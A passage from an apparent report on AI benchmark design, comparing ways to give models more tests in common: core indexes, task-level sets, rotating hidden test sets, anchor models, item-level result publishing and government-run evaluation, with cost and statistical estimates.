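Several designs aim to give models more tests in common without reducing the field to a few benchmarks. The cost estimates below use two prices given earlier. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $500 per run of one model on one benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam offered about $200 in prizes per final question. Agent tests and expert questions are unusually expensive, but neither price includes staff costs.

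One option is to compare models on a common set of tests and retire older ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests, grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. Other current tests stay outside the index, and 14 older ones, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, are on a "legacy" list. Running a new model on nine tests would cost about $4,500 at the agent price.

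Retiring a saturated benchmark makes it harder to compare new models with older ones, but further improvements are hard to detect if it stays in use. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. With the paired formula, the multiple is probably closer to 10 to 30, because models near 98% disagree on fewer items. Even then, most benchmarks would have far too few items to detect the smaller improvement.

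An organiser can build a core set from individual tasks in many benchmarks rather than from whole benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) takes this approach for agents. Among 16 systems, a single factor explained 67% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32% of the variation in individual task results. Part of this gap is noise, since a result on one task is less reliable than an average, but the gap also suggests that overall scores hide differences between tasks.

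*MEGA-Bench* (2024) goes further, with over 500 tasks that combine text with images or other media and about 15 examples per task. The variance of its overall scores fell quickly as the number of examples per task increased, then more slowly beyond seven. This design measures an average efficiently, as the budget formula predicts, but it measures individual tasks poorly, because with 15 items the gap between two models has a standard error of about 10 points.

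The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions. After each round, the organisers release the used set for development and switch to a fresh one. Five rounds would need 6,500 items if each set had 1,300, enough to detect the 3-point gap between Cedar and Rowan. At $200 per item, that would cost $1.3 million.

Kaggle's split into public and hidden parts takes less work because it needs only one hidden set, but that set is no longer fresh once people start using its scores to improve their models. Testing closed models also means sending the hidden questions to servers run by the developer or a hosting company, so organisers have to trust those companies not to save the questions.

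**Planned anchors.** The creators of each new benchmark could run the same ten established models on it as anchors, alongside any others they wanted to test. At the agent price, this would add about $5,000 per benchmark. In the example with 30 different benchmarks per model, ten anchors would reduce the standard error from 4.1 to about 1.4 points, close to the 1.2 points for shared benchmarks. This assumes that a harder benchmark lowers every model's score by about the same amount. In a later study of benchmark agreement, Perlitz and colleagues also recommend using at least ten models, but they suggest choosing them at random. The anchors would need replacing from time to time, because old models will score close to zero on hard new tests.

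**Publishing item-level results** is probably the easiest improvement, because evaluators already have the data. For Cedar and Rowan, pairing the results by item helps about as much as doubling the number of items. Epoch AI publishes detailed logs for most of the benchmarks it runs, behind a test that keeps out bots. For its difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it shows logs for only ten public questions, to keep the others from leaking. Evaluators could still allow paired comparisons on a private test by publishing an ID for each question and whether each model got it right.

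Solanke argues that the main problem in safety testing is fragmentation, not a shortage of benchmarks. The paper proposes that every new benchmark define its metrics exactly, that test suites used in deployment decisions be checked for gaps and duplication, and that maintenance count as part of a benchmark's quality. These measures would mostly require researchers' time. They would make scores easier to interpret, but they would not give two models more tests in common unless someone also paid to run both models on the same tests.

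A government institute could run a common core of benchmarks itself, which would make the results less dependent on developers. Testing 30 new models a year on nine agent benchmarks would cost about $135,000 with one run per model on each benchmark, or just over $1 million with eight. The institute would also need access to closed models, and its choice of tests would be very influential.

A government can also help without choosing the tests. Epoch AI runs its tests with the UK government's free Inspect software and a public library of benchmarks that volunteers have adapted for Inspect. Each adapted benchmark saves later users most of the set-up work, so they can run more tests on the same budget.
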